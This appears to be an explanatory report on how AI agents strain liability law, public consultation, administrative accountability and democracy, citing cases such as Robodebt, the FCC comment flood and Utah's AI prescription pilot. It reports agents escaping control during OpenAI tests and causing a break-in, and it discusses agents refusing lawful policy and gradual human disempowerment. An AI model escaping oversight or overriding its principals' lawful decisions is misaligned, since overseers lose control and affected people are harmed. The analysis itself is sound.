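### California's case against OpenAI

In its November 2026 lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, California is instead suing on behalf of the public. The state makes two claims, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). One is under the Unfair Competition Law, which requires the state to prove an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The other is public nuisance, which means interfering with rights shared by a community or many people. Neither requires the state to prove that a particular Californian lost money.

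California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but publicly disclosed only 27. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out, according to the Associated Press.

California wants court orders changing OpenAI's practices and the return of any profits from the alleged violations. It also wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted a million misled customers instead, they would total $5 billion. The court orders may matter more than the penalties because they could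 require safeguards before another break-in. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim to recover most of its losses.

### Several defendants and no wrongful act

These cases support the view that existing law already covers most harms from agents. Claimants can often sue several companies and don't always have to work out how to divide the blame. When the EU directive makes two companies liable for the same damage, the victim can collect the full amount from either. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other.

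Joint liability can also encourage care. In the earlier example, a firm with $1 million causes $10 million of harm, and victims trace half of such cases. If a rich developer is jointly liable, it has to pay the remaining $9 million in those cases. Together, the firm and the developer then expect to pay $50,000. The $20,000 safeguard would halve the risk and save them $25,000, so it is now worth buying, and the developer has a reason to insist on it.

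One objection to joint liability is that rich companies would pay for other people's wrongs. The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users’ Securities Violations* (2024) argues that claimants would pursue AI companies because they are prominent and seem able to pay, even where a user was directly responsible. The objection is strongest when the developer could not have prevented the misuse. But each defendant must first be liable under some doctrine, so joint liability does not by itself make an innocent company pay.

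It is harder to argue that existing law is enough when disadvantages build up without any wrongful act. If a retailer's agent wins an extra $4 from each of a million customers by bargaining well, the customers lose $4 million, but the retailer has broken no promise and sold nothing defective. A class action can combine a million small claims only if each one is valid. There may be nobody to sue when companies hire fewer graduates because agents do the junior work, or when officials misread many genuine AI-written comments.

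Discrimination law can sometimes deal with harm that builds up across many employers. As *Mobley* shows, treating a shared screening tool as one policy lets claimants use its combined results. If a tool passes 30% of younger applicants and 25% of older ones, an employer with 25 applicants in each group would pass seven or eight younger people and about six older ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across 100 such employers, the tool would pass about 750 younger people and 625 older ones, which would almost never happen by chance.

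But this works only for characteristics that the law protects, such as age, race and disability, which generally don't include having less money or a weaker agent. Making it easier to sue would not help with most of the cumulative harm to equality and public debate, because people have no legal grounds to sue over it. That harm is therefore a matter for taxes, competition policy and regulation.

### Strict liability, insurance and legal personhood

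For harms that have a victim and a cause, one possible reform is to make the company that runs or develops an agent strictly liable, so that it pays even if it was careful. Victims would no longer need to find a careless decision in millions of lines of logs. Strict liability also affects how many agents a company runs, because the company would run an agent only if the benefits to the company exceeded all the harm it had to pay for. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care can run a thousand risky agents without paying for the accidents that remain.

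Strict liability could discourage useful agents, because companies would pay for the harm but would not receive all the benefits. For instance, a free medical assistant might save many lives and earn its maker nothing, but still expose the maker to lawsuits over rare mistakes. Lawmakers could limit strict liability to agents that control dangerous equipment or move large sums of money. Victims would still have to trace the harm to its source, and a firm with few assets could not pay for it.

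Compulsory insurance would address the shortage of assets. Most countries already require drivers to have it, partly because few of them could pay for a serious injury. If the firm with $1 million had to insure itself for $10 million, the insurer's expected cost would be $50,000 when victims trace half of the harms. An insurer that could verify the $20,000 safeguard could cut the premium by $25,000, so the firm would buy the safeguard. The premium might drive some small firms out of business, but an agent may not be worth running if it can't earn enough to cover the harm it is expected to cause.

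Insurers would struggle to price a new risk that changes with every model. They also depend on customers not all having accidents at once. If 1,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance per year of causing $10 million of harm, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $100 million, and would very rarely face more than twenty. If all the firms use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that affects them all, the average cost is the same. But the insurer would pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one, which would take a hundred years to collect if premiums only covered the average cost. Insurers might refuse to cover such faults, or governments might have to cover the largest losses. The EU directive allows national schemes to compensate victims when a liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money.

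Legal personhood, which companies already have, would let an agent own money and be sued in its own right. The main attraction is that a victim could claim against the agent's money even if nobody could find the agent's owner. Maritime law similarly lets claimants have a ship seized and sold to pay a debt.

But a company's directors and shareholders care whether it loses money, and an agent may not care whether it loses its own. Personhood could also shield the people behind the agent from liability. An owner could give each of a thousand agents a fund of $10,000, and if one of them caused a $10 million accident, the victims could claim only that agent's $10,000. Requiring each agent to hold $10 million would solve this, but compulsory insurance could provide the same money without making the agent a person.

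## What changes when public bodies receive and make decisions through agents

A court can make a company pay for its agent's mistake, but a public body also has to answer to people who have no claim for damages. Suppose a council wants to close a bus route. Residents send objections, officials weigh them, and the council publishes its decision and its reasons, which residents can challenge on appeal or at the next election. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe government as a loop like this and argue that AI could damage each part of it. Agents might send more objections than officials can read, or make decisions that nobody can reconstruct. The companies that build the agents might also gain influence over what the council treats as a reasonable answer.

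### Fake comments before agents

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that 18 million of the 22 million comments it received were fake. HuffPost reports that internet providers had funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million comments, some in the names of dead people. One student sent another 7.7 million in favour of keeping the rule, using names generated by software. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, notes that investigators found no evidence that the providers had direct knowledge of the fraud.

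None of this required a language model. The commission's chairman had announced the plan before most of the comments arrived, so the fake ones may not have changed the outcome.

Until September 2026, inflating a comment count was even easier. Regulations.gov, the American government's comment website, asked people who attached a file how many people it represented, and added any number up to 999,999 to the public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe a test in which they raised one total from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on new rules for federal grants, when the true figure was about 164,000.

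These totals matter less in law than the news coverage suggests. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that American agencies have to consider the substance of comments but not their number. A thousand copies of an argument should therefore count no more than one. Elected officials are free to give numbers more weight.

### Southern California's 20,000 emails

In June 2025 the board that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles voted 7–5 against charging fees on new gas heaters. It had received over 20,000 emails opposing the plan, whereas most agenda items attract fewer than ten. A consultant had organised the emails through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

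Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied. Two had sent a letter and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of senders who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written.

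CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but the consultant says almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened a legal challenge. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI changed the result, though it is good evidence that officials can't tell who is writing to them. State and local politicians have asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) by the Sierra Club, an environmental group that had supported the rules.

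### Floods of genuine requests

Real people using AI agents can also overload a public office. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests that is caused by AI agents and substantially strains a service. It counts chatbots with tools such as web search as agents. A search of 12 countries found 84 potential cases, including only those where officials or another reputable source had linked the surge to AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blame AI-written claims for a 55% rise in cases in 2025. Some of the letters were over 4,000 pages long.

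In 87% of the cases, the main cause was that legally sophisticated text had become easy to produce. People usually still submitted it by hand, and the researchers found no sign yet of agents using government websites on their own. The surges could therefore grow once agents can both write and submit the text.

The study can't show how much AI contributed. Only 25 of the cases have figures over time, and some increases began before ChatGPT came out. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies facing rising demand, and found that none seemed to have formally analysed AI's role. In *What are people complaining about?*, England's Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman reports a 65% rise in complaints about benefits and tax, which it links to failing services and a crisis of public confidence. Both explanations may be right, since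 poor services give people more to complain about and AI makes complaining easier.

The number of submissions can add more to a public body's workload than their length. RadicalxChange's *Building the canals before the flood* describes a council consultation in which supporters of a go-kart track, with help from AI, made 3,682 submissions totalling 345,000 words. The track's operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read them. Reading alone would take about four working days at 200 words a minute. The 45-day figure is plausible if staff have to log and summarise each submission, since it allows about five and a half minutes for each.

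Schmitz and colleagues judge the damage so far to be moderate and expect that governments can stop most floods. The quickest methods are fees, limits on requests and mandatory in-person appointments. Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. But as with job applications, a fee would be hardest on people with the least money, while a company that profits from each claim could easily pay it. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* notes that British authorities can already refuse information requests that are vexatious or would cost too much to answer. These rules limit burdensome requests without charging for the rest.

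### Claims that people never used to make

A surge may also mean that more people are getting what they were already legally entitled to. Many people miss out on benefits because they don't know the rules, can't manage the forms or can't face another call to the office. An agent could find the right benefits, fill in the forms, gather the documents and keep track of deadlines. It could also make small claims worth pursuing. Computer Weekly puts the cost of having an agent write and submit an appeal against a home's council tax band at about 12p.

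Officials can benefit as well. In *AI in complaints* (2026), the Ombudsman Western Australia tells agencies that AI helps vulnerable people put a complaint into words, and that clearer complaints are easier to resolve. But Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service says that AI-written complaints often cite laws that don't exist, which causes delays (Lipson, *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*). There is no evidence that claimants who use AI win more often in the German courts.

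Wider access also costs money. Suppose a million people are entitled to £1,000 a year and 60% of them claim it, at a cost of £600 million. If agents raise the proportion to 90%, the cost rises to £900 million. The extra £300 million goes to people who were always entitled to it, but a government that had budgeted for £600 million might cut the payment by a third. Everyone who was already claiming without an agent would then lose £333 a year. Schmitz and colleagues note that Britain's benefits ministry bases its budgets on past rates of claiming.

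TNO Vector's *When AI floods government services* suggests paying some benefits automatically when the government already holds the necessary records. This would end the flood of applications for those benefits and help people who have no agent, but departments would have to share more personal data.

### Reading every submission

Agents could also help officials read public comments. If each of the 164,000 comments on the American grant rules took five minutes, one official working full time would need over seven years to read them all. An agent could group the repeated arguments in a day and pick out a single letter from an engineer who had noticed a mistake. In a quarter of the 84 flooding cases, governments responded by introducing AI tools, including one that analyses comments on British planning proposals.

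Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that any tool that ranks public comments determines who gets heard. An agent that underrates clumsy writing would keep officials from hearing the people who most need help. Officials could test for this by reading a random sample of the comments the agent ranked as unimportant.

Governments can also choose the participants. In 2024 Taiwan invited 447 randomly selected citizens to discuss fake advertisements that impersonated public figures. They met in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The resulting law made platforms liable for such advertisements. The number of these advertisements fell by 94% within a year, although other measures may have contributed. Random selection stops lobbyists from filling the discussion with volunteers, but 447 people can't supply every useful fact, so a government would still need to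 let anybody write in.

### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits affair

Two scandals show how automated decisions weakened accountability before agents existed. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the software averaged annual income from tax records over the whole year. Someone might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would average their income to A$1,000 a fortnight and wrongly calculate that they had failed to report that amount in every fortnight they were unemployed.

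Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials checked suspected debts with employers. Under the scheme, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia.

The technical fault was that an average can't show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight, which simple arithmetic would have revealed. The scheme survived for political and administrative reasons. According to a royal commission's 2023 report, departmental lawyers warned in 2014 that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet left this out. When tribunal members overturned individual debts, the department generally neither appealed nor fixed the scheme, so it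 avoided a binding judgment until 2019.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters, and the government resigned over this in January 2021. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to score claims for risk, and claimants without Dutch nationality received higher scores because of it. Officials examined the families with high scores, but Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that the system gave officials no reasons for the scores.

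People chose to use nationality, and the missing reasons were partly a technical problem. The size of the bills came from how officials read a 2005 law, so removing the model's bias would have changed which families received ruinous bills but not the amounts. Officials took the law to mean that parents had to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not account for part of their costs. A parent who had received €10,000 could have to repay all of it because €200 was unaccounted for. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until 2019.

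### Decisions that nobody can reconstruct

Investigators could write down Robodebt's formula and prove it wrong. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that this would be much harder with a language model, because its written reasons may not match how it reached its decision. A court can cross-examine an official but has no reliable way to cross-examine a model. A model can also decide millions of cases, far more than any appeal body could hear, and its maker may cite trade secrets to keep inspectors out. The researchers believe institutions might cope with any one of these problems but not with all of them together.

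A large number of decisions is less of an obstacle to audits than to appeals. If 1% of a million decisions are wrong, a careful check of 1,000 random cases would find about ten mistakes and estimate the error rate to within roughly 0.6 percentage points. A similar check would have exposed Robodebt within weeks. An auditor can also submit the same file to a model twice, changing only the claimant's nationality, and compare the results, which would be hard to do with an official. Both methods require access to the model and a record of each decision, including the model's version and the evidence it used. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want governments to make such records compulsory.

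Courts can also penalise poor reasoning. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former American officials warn that judges may overturn regulations agencies write with AI. But agencies could respond by using agents to write more convincing justifications for decisions the agencies would have made anyway. Broughel calls this "scrutability theater" in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026). The legal scholar Nick Caputo, whose optimism Broughel criticises, agrees that agencies need the right incentives.

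Errors might spread further if agents in different departments relied on one another. Darius and colleagues describe a hypothetical welfare system that turns into a social scoring system without anybody planning it. For instance, a housing agent might mark a tenant as unreliable after a missed appointment, and a benefits agent might treat that mark as a sign of fraud. A third agent would then see two warnings that both came from the same missed appointment. The researchers knew of no welfare system that used interacting agents in late 2025, but the possibility is a reason to keep track of where each warning came from.

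### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Utah itself isn't making these decisions. It has suspended some of its licensing rules so that a private company's AI can do work the state normally reserves for professionals. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

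| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a sample every week |

Robodebt removed the human check from a vast number of cases at once, whereas Utah removes it gradually, after physicians have had a chance to find mistakes. Utah's approach also spares physicians from rubber-stamping thousands of nearly identical prescriptions. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, find that public bodies tend to rely on occasional approvals, but agents need continuous supervision. Utah's weekly checks are a step towards continuous supervision.

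The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and states that it does not endorse the technology. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue under any law that the agreement doesn't waive.

The pilot has shown that a state can write a staged plan and find a company willing to follow it. It is two months old, and news coverage has described its design but no results. Even 500 patients without a serious mistake would prove little about rare mistakes. If one prescription in 1,000 were dangerous, there would be a 61% chance (0.999^500) of seeing none in the first 500. If physicians then checked 5% of prescriptions, they would find a dangerous one only about once in every 20,000 prescriptions issued.

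That may be acceptable for acne creams, since most mistakes would be mild and reversible. Success with them would be little evidence that AI can be trusted with insulin or decisions on disability benefits. Utah also launched AI pilots for repeat prescriptions and pelvic floor therapy at about the same time, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose stronger safeguards for higher-stakes uses. A court could use AI for research memos with few formalities, but a system that recommended bail would require disclosure to the defendant, a full record, a human signature and a route of appeal.

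### Whose values an agent applies

A public agent can be accurate and easy to audit and still apply values that no voter chose. AI companies write rules for how their models should behave, including what the models refuse to do and how they handle disputed subjects. Suppose a city offers teenagers an agent for health questions. If a 15-year-old asks about contraception, the agent might explain the options or tell them to speak to a parent first. If the city hasn't specified which it should do, the agent will follow the developer's default.

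Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this normative centralisation. They compare it with the power of controlling an international payment network, except that a country knows when somebody has cut off its payments. A developer's values come as part of a useful product, so officials may not notice that they have adopted them. The researchers describe how influence could pass to developers, but they don't measure how often it has.

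Governments can resist a model's defaults by giving it their own instructions, training it further, or running a downloadable model on their own computers. Small towns may lack the staff for this, but a group of towns or countries could share one adapted model if they agreed on whose values it should follow. In experiments that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite, representative groups of citizens drafted rules for a model. The resulting model was about as safe as one with rules from its developer, and it showed less bias. Buying from several companies would also make it easier for a government to replace a model whose defaults it disliked.

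The rules a developer sets for an agent might sometimes protect citizens from their own government. Robodebt continued even after frontline staff warned managers that it was producing false debts. An agent that refused to send demands without a lawful basis would have been harder to overrule than a junior official. But the power to make agents refuse would also let a company block a lawful policy it disliked, and citizens can't vote a company out. A government could reduce both dangers by publishing the rules its agents follow and requiring the agents to report every refusal to an independent body, such as an ombudsman or a court.

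## Whether the three processes reinforce each other, and the case against the argument

Wider inequality, a worse information environment and weaker accountability would be easier to fix if they were separate problems. Voters who understood how agents were affecting wages could elect a government that taxed the gains, and an accountable regulator could stop companies from misleading those voters. Pessimists fear that agents will cause all three problems at once, so that each blocks the remedy for the others.

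### A loop with three links

In the proposed loop, people and companies that profit from agents can use the money to buy both better agents and influence over voters and officials. They use that influence to weaken the rules and regulators that restrain them. Weaker oversight lets them keep more of their profits, which they can again spend on agents and influence.

To confirm that wealth buys influence through agents, researchers would have to show that richer people and companies run better agents and that these agents change what voters or officials decide. In Anthropic's market experiment, the better model got better prices, but nobody has measured how agent use varies with income. Money has bought large numbers of fake comments on net neutrality and AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, but neither case shows that officials or voters changed their decisions.

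The sums could become much larger. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar pointed out in September 2025 that Americans earn over $12.5 trillion a year in wages and salaries, while Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta had combined revenue of about $2.06 trillion in 2024. If those five companies captured a sixth of those wages and salaries by selling agents that did the work, their revenue would double. Competition between them would reduce the amount they captured.

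To show that influence weakens oversight, we would need a case where a regulator dropped a rule after heavy lobbying while a similar regulator that wasn't lobbied kept it. The clearest examples come from older industries. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites the tobacco companies' decades-long campaign to shape government policy and public attitudes. Southern California's air board rejected fees on gas heaters after an organised email campaign, but the board also faced other pressures. Governments have also acted against AI companies despite the companies' wealth. California sued OpenAI, and the European Union extended product liability to software.

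Researchers could test whether weak oversight protects wealth by comparing what companies earn from agents under strict and lax enforcement. So far there are only hints. RealPage accepted limits on its rent-setting software after a lawsuit, and Instacart dropped its price tests after bad publicity. Both practices would probably have continued without this scrutiny, but neither case shows how much money was at stake.

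Even if all three links exist, the effect may shrink with each round. Suppose a company's wealth rises by 10% and each link passes on half of the change. Influence then rises by 5%, oversight weakens by 2.5%, and wealth rises by another 1.25%. After all later rounds, the total rise in wealth is about 11.4%. If each link instead passes on 110% of the change, the first round adds 13.3% and every later round adds more than the one before. But if public opposition cancels half of each round's gain, the total rise levels off at about 30%. The argument therefore depends on the strength of the links and of public opposition, and nobody has estimated either for agents.

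### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how such a loop could end. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people reasonably well both because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to function. Shops supply coffee because customers have money, which most earn by working. Governments pay for schools partly because they need skilled taxpayers, and they avoid provoking the public too far partly because police and soldiers might refuse to obey.

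If agents replace workers, officials and soldiers, institutions no longer need people. People's deliberate control over them also weakens, since a strike achieves little when the employer can manage without the strikers. This can happen even if every agent obeys and none seeks power. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.

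An ideology that ruins the communities that believe in it tends to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that culture would lose this safeguard if agents could keep an ideology going without human believers.

One institution might make up for another's failure. For example, the government could tax AI profits and pay everybody a basic income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem without solving it, because citizens would depend on the state for their income but the state would no longer depend on their taxes. They compare this to rentier states, which get their revenue from sources such as oil instead of broad taxes.

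Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report that states that get most of their revenue from natural resources are consistently less accountable to their citizens. They add that power has four sources, which the sociologist Michael Mann listed as economic, ideological, military and political. In the past, when the rich captured a government, a mass movement or the threat of unrest could still restore some balance. Agents might weaken ordinary people's power from all four sources at once.

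The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive a change in who pays for them. The labour share would also have to fall much further than the few points it has recently lost in the United States before a government stopped depending heavily on its workers for revenue. With a 30% tax on wages and a 15% tax on capital income, wages provide 75% of the revenue from the two taxes when the labour share is 60%, and 67% when it is 50%. They still provide half when the labour share is one third, but only 18% when it is 10%.

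Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track measures that would give earlier warning, such as AI's own share of national output, how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. They also distinguish two kinds of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people have less and less say even as they grow richer, so ordinary economic statistics would look healthy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

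### Critics of gradual disempowerment

People can hand over decisions without losing power for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that they routinely do this while keeping ways to change the goals and the rules. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects workers to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with agents working alone. In the meantime, institutions would still need many people, who could use that leverage to demand protection.

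Voting might be enough to protect people. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a proposal for "A-corps", a legal form through which AI systems could accumulate resources, and argues that people could still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that elections can continue while mattering less. Politicians might rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones, and voters might be unable to follow what the government was doing. But Kulveit and colleagues don't show that voters in any country have lost control this way.

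Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the more basic criticism that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it down. In their scenario, society moves towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised against new technologies. People also react to what they expect. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, fear of agents could produce strikes, new parties or bans long before agents could replace most workers.

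Some institutions have already resisted. Conference organisers restricted submissions when they received large numbers of AI-assisted papers, and the American government closed the loophole that let anybody inflate a comment count. These were small repairs by institutions that still worked, so they don't show that a weakened institution could repair itself. Jedlička's argument is not very reassuring either, because the conflict that stops a gradual decline could itself be violent or destructive.

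### Which features of agents matter

Lazar and Cuéllar make a narrower argument than Kulveit and colleagues. They assume agents that can do a wide range of tasks as well as a competent or expert person but still need people to assign the work. They ask which features of such agents make particular harms or benefits more likely, given the strains democracies are already under, but don't predict whether the agents will be good or bad for democracy overall.

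They name four such strains: economic inequality and stagnation, a polluted public debate, the power of large companies, and elected leaders who use the law to dismantle checks on their own power. By their figures, just over a quarter of people live in a democracy, down from almost half in 2016. AI agents are being introduced during this decline, though they did not cause it.

Lazar and Cuéllar describe a different route from inequality to weak accountability than Kulveit and colleagues, who worry that governments will stop needing citizens. They argue that citizens who lose their jobs may vote for leaders who promise drastic change and then attack the courts and the press. They compare this with the loss of American factory jobs after China joined the World Trade Organization. Employment took over a decade to recover, and the resentment, along with cultural causes, helped create support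 for such leaders. Researchers could test this argument within a few years by comparing towns that lose a lot of office work with similar towns that don't.

The agents' obedience is another concern. A president's orders normally pass through officials and soldiers, who can object or refuse. Agents that carry out every instruction would remove that safeguard. AI companions could also make manipulation easier, because people are more open to influence from somebody they trust and like than from an advertisement. The eight-week experiment with a biased assistant found little effect, but it tested a general-purpose chatbot, not a companion people had grown attached to.

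Lazar and Cuéllar would welcome agents that help citizens organise, understand their rights or resist surveillance, but would oppose using them to replace public debate or collective decisions. People who lose a vote have more reason to accept the result if they can see how it came about, but few could inspect a large AI model well enough to see how it reached a decision.

### Slow adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, is the best-known case against expecting rapid upheaval. It compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and distinguishes invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review on the law site Jotwell, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use it is diffusion. Diffusion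 is slow because companies have to reorganise their work and comply with regulations, which gives institutions time to adapt.

Agents improved very quickly in 2026, but that was progress in invention and innovation rather than adoption. Only about a quarter of American companies use AI, and unemployment is still low. In May, Google announced that agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors objected that the "single prompt" behind it ran to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs, but they accepted it as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

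Such results weaken any forecast that relies on agents being unreliable, but refuting the claim about diffusion would require evidence that companies were reorganising much faster than they did for earlier technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion piece from 2025, makes a similar point about GPT-5, whose disappointing release won the thesis new supporters. A single model's performance, whether weak or strong, is a poor reason to accept or reject the thesis.

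Slow diffusion protects jobs better than it protects public debate or public offices. A citizen can use a chatbot to write a complaint without waiting for any organisation to change how it works, but the office that receives it may need years to approve new software. Slow adoption by institutions can therefore worsen the overload from AI-written complaints. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly note that attackers can misuse AI without waiting for organisations to adopt it.

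The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the labour market but, by their account, thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that controls on nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas AI has no such bottleneck and rivals can match the best models within months. They also warn that emergency powers bypass normal democratic checks, so a government could weaken accountability while trying to protect the public. They would rather invest in society's ability to withstand attacks.

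Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concede that institutions eventually adapted to the printing press and the internet. They doubt that institutions will adapt again without deliberate effort, because they may have years instead of decades to do so, and because concentrated wealth can weaken the political organisations that would push for reform. But this reply depends on the three processes already reinforcing each other to some extent, which is the point in dispute.

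### Rivals who copy each other

Lazar and Cuéllar note that if a new tool gives one side an unfair advantage in an election, the other side will use it in the next one. Radio, television and social media all raised fears that one party would gain lasting control of voters.

Copying is getting easier in 2026 because agents are getting cheaper and downloadable models are close behind the best closed ones. But Republican-affiliated groups were behind most of the AI-generated ads in the midterms, so the other side had not yet caught up or had chosen not to. The 2028 elections will be a better test of whether it does.

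Copying restores the balance between the rivals, but it doesn't help everyone else. If two parties each send voters 1,000 misleading messages, neither gains an advantage, but voters have 2,000 messages to check. Copying can also come too late if the winner of one election changes the rules before the next. Outside politics, the weaker side often can't copy the stronger one. A tenant can buy the same agent as a landlord who owns 5,000 flats, but can't buy the landlord's lease data.

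### Older causes

Lazar and Cuéllar warn researchers about the tendency to blame a new technology for harms that began before it. Early in the generative AI boom, many predicted that fake content would bring down democracies, but so far it has been almost irrelevant compared with other threats. They also think the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica exaggerated when it claimed it could manipulate voters at will.

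The objection applies to much of the evidence about agents. The labour share was falling decades before agents existed, Stack Overflow was losing questions before ChatGPT, and Robodebt needed only simple arithmetic. Faster progress in AI doesn't answer the objection, because a more capable agent is no more likely to have caused a trend that began in the 1980s. It may also make causes harder to separate, because prices, products and laws are changing at once.

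However, an older cause doesn't rule out a newer one. Researchers can test the objection by comparing similar cases with and without AI, as some did when they removed Google's AI summaries for a random group of users and measured the effect on clicks. Nobody has run a comparable test of whether agents weaken democratic oversight, so that claim remains much less certain.

### Agents for the defence

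Agents can protect people as well as exploit them. Lazar and Cuéllar imagine a personal agent that blocks surveillance, warns its user about manipulation and fights an unfair lawsuit. Agents could also check facts, audit public decisions and find security flaws before attackers do. Every improvement in agents in 2026 also gave defenders a better tool, so faster progress does not by itself favour attackers.

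But a defence has to be in place when the attack comes. OpenAI monitored its agents' reasoning in much of its work, but not in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Small businesses and town councils are likely to leave bigger gaps. Lazar and Cuéllar point out that attackers don't need to discover new flaws to harm organisations that neglect their security.

It is hard to rely on both slow diffusion and strong defences, because organisations that take a decade to adopt agents will also take a long time to adopt the agents that protect them. Public money could speed up the defensive uses, and Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest heavily in resilience, but they admit that governments have been reluctant to do so.

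### What 272 experts expected

The survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, gives a rough idea of how seriously specialists take these dangers. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and revise their answers. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

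For each of 24 risks, experts assigned probabilities totalling 100% to five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for the four risks closest to the argument about agents.

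| Risk | Business as usual | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Failure of governance | About 14% | 5–10% |
| False or misleading information | 13% | 5–10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 11% |

In the survey, concentration of power and inequality were among only five risks that stayed above 10% even with precautions. This may be because, as one expert wrote, the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, so their advantage reinforces itself. That reasoning is close to the proposed loop, but the survey had no question about whether one risk makes another worse, and most of its questions concerned AI in general, not agents.

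"Catastrophic" also covers outcomes as different as over a million deaths, the global collapse of democracy, and financial losses of more than $100 billion. $100 billion is less than 1% of a year's American wages. One participant pointed out that a million software engineers who each lost a $100,000 salary for a year would reach the threshold, even if society was better off overall. The figures for inequality are therefore not estimates of the chance that society breaks down.

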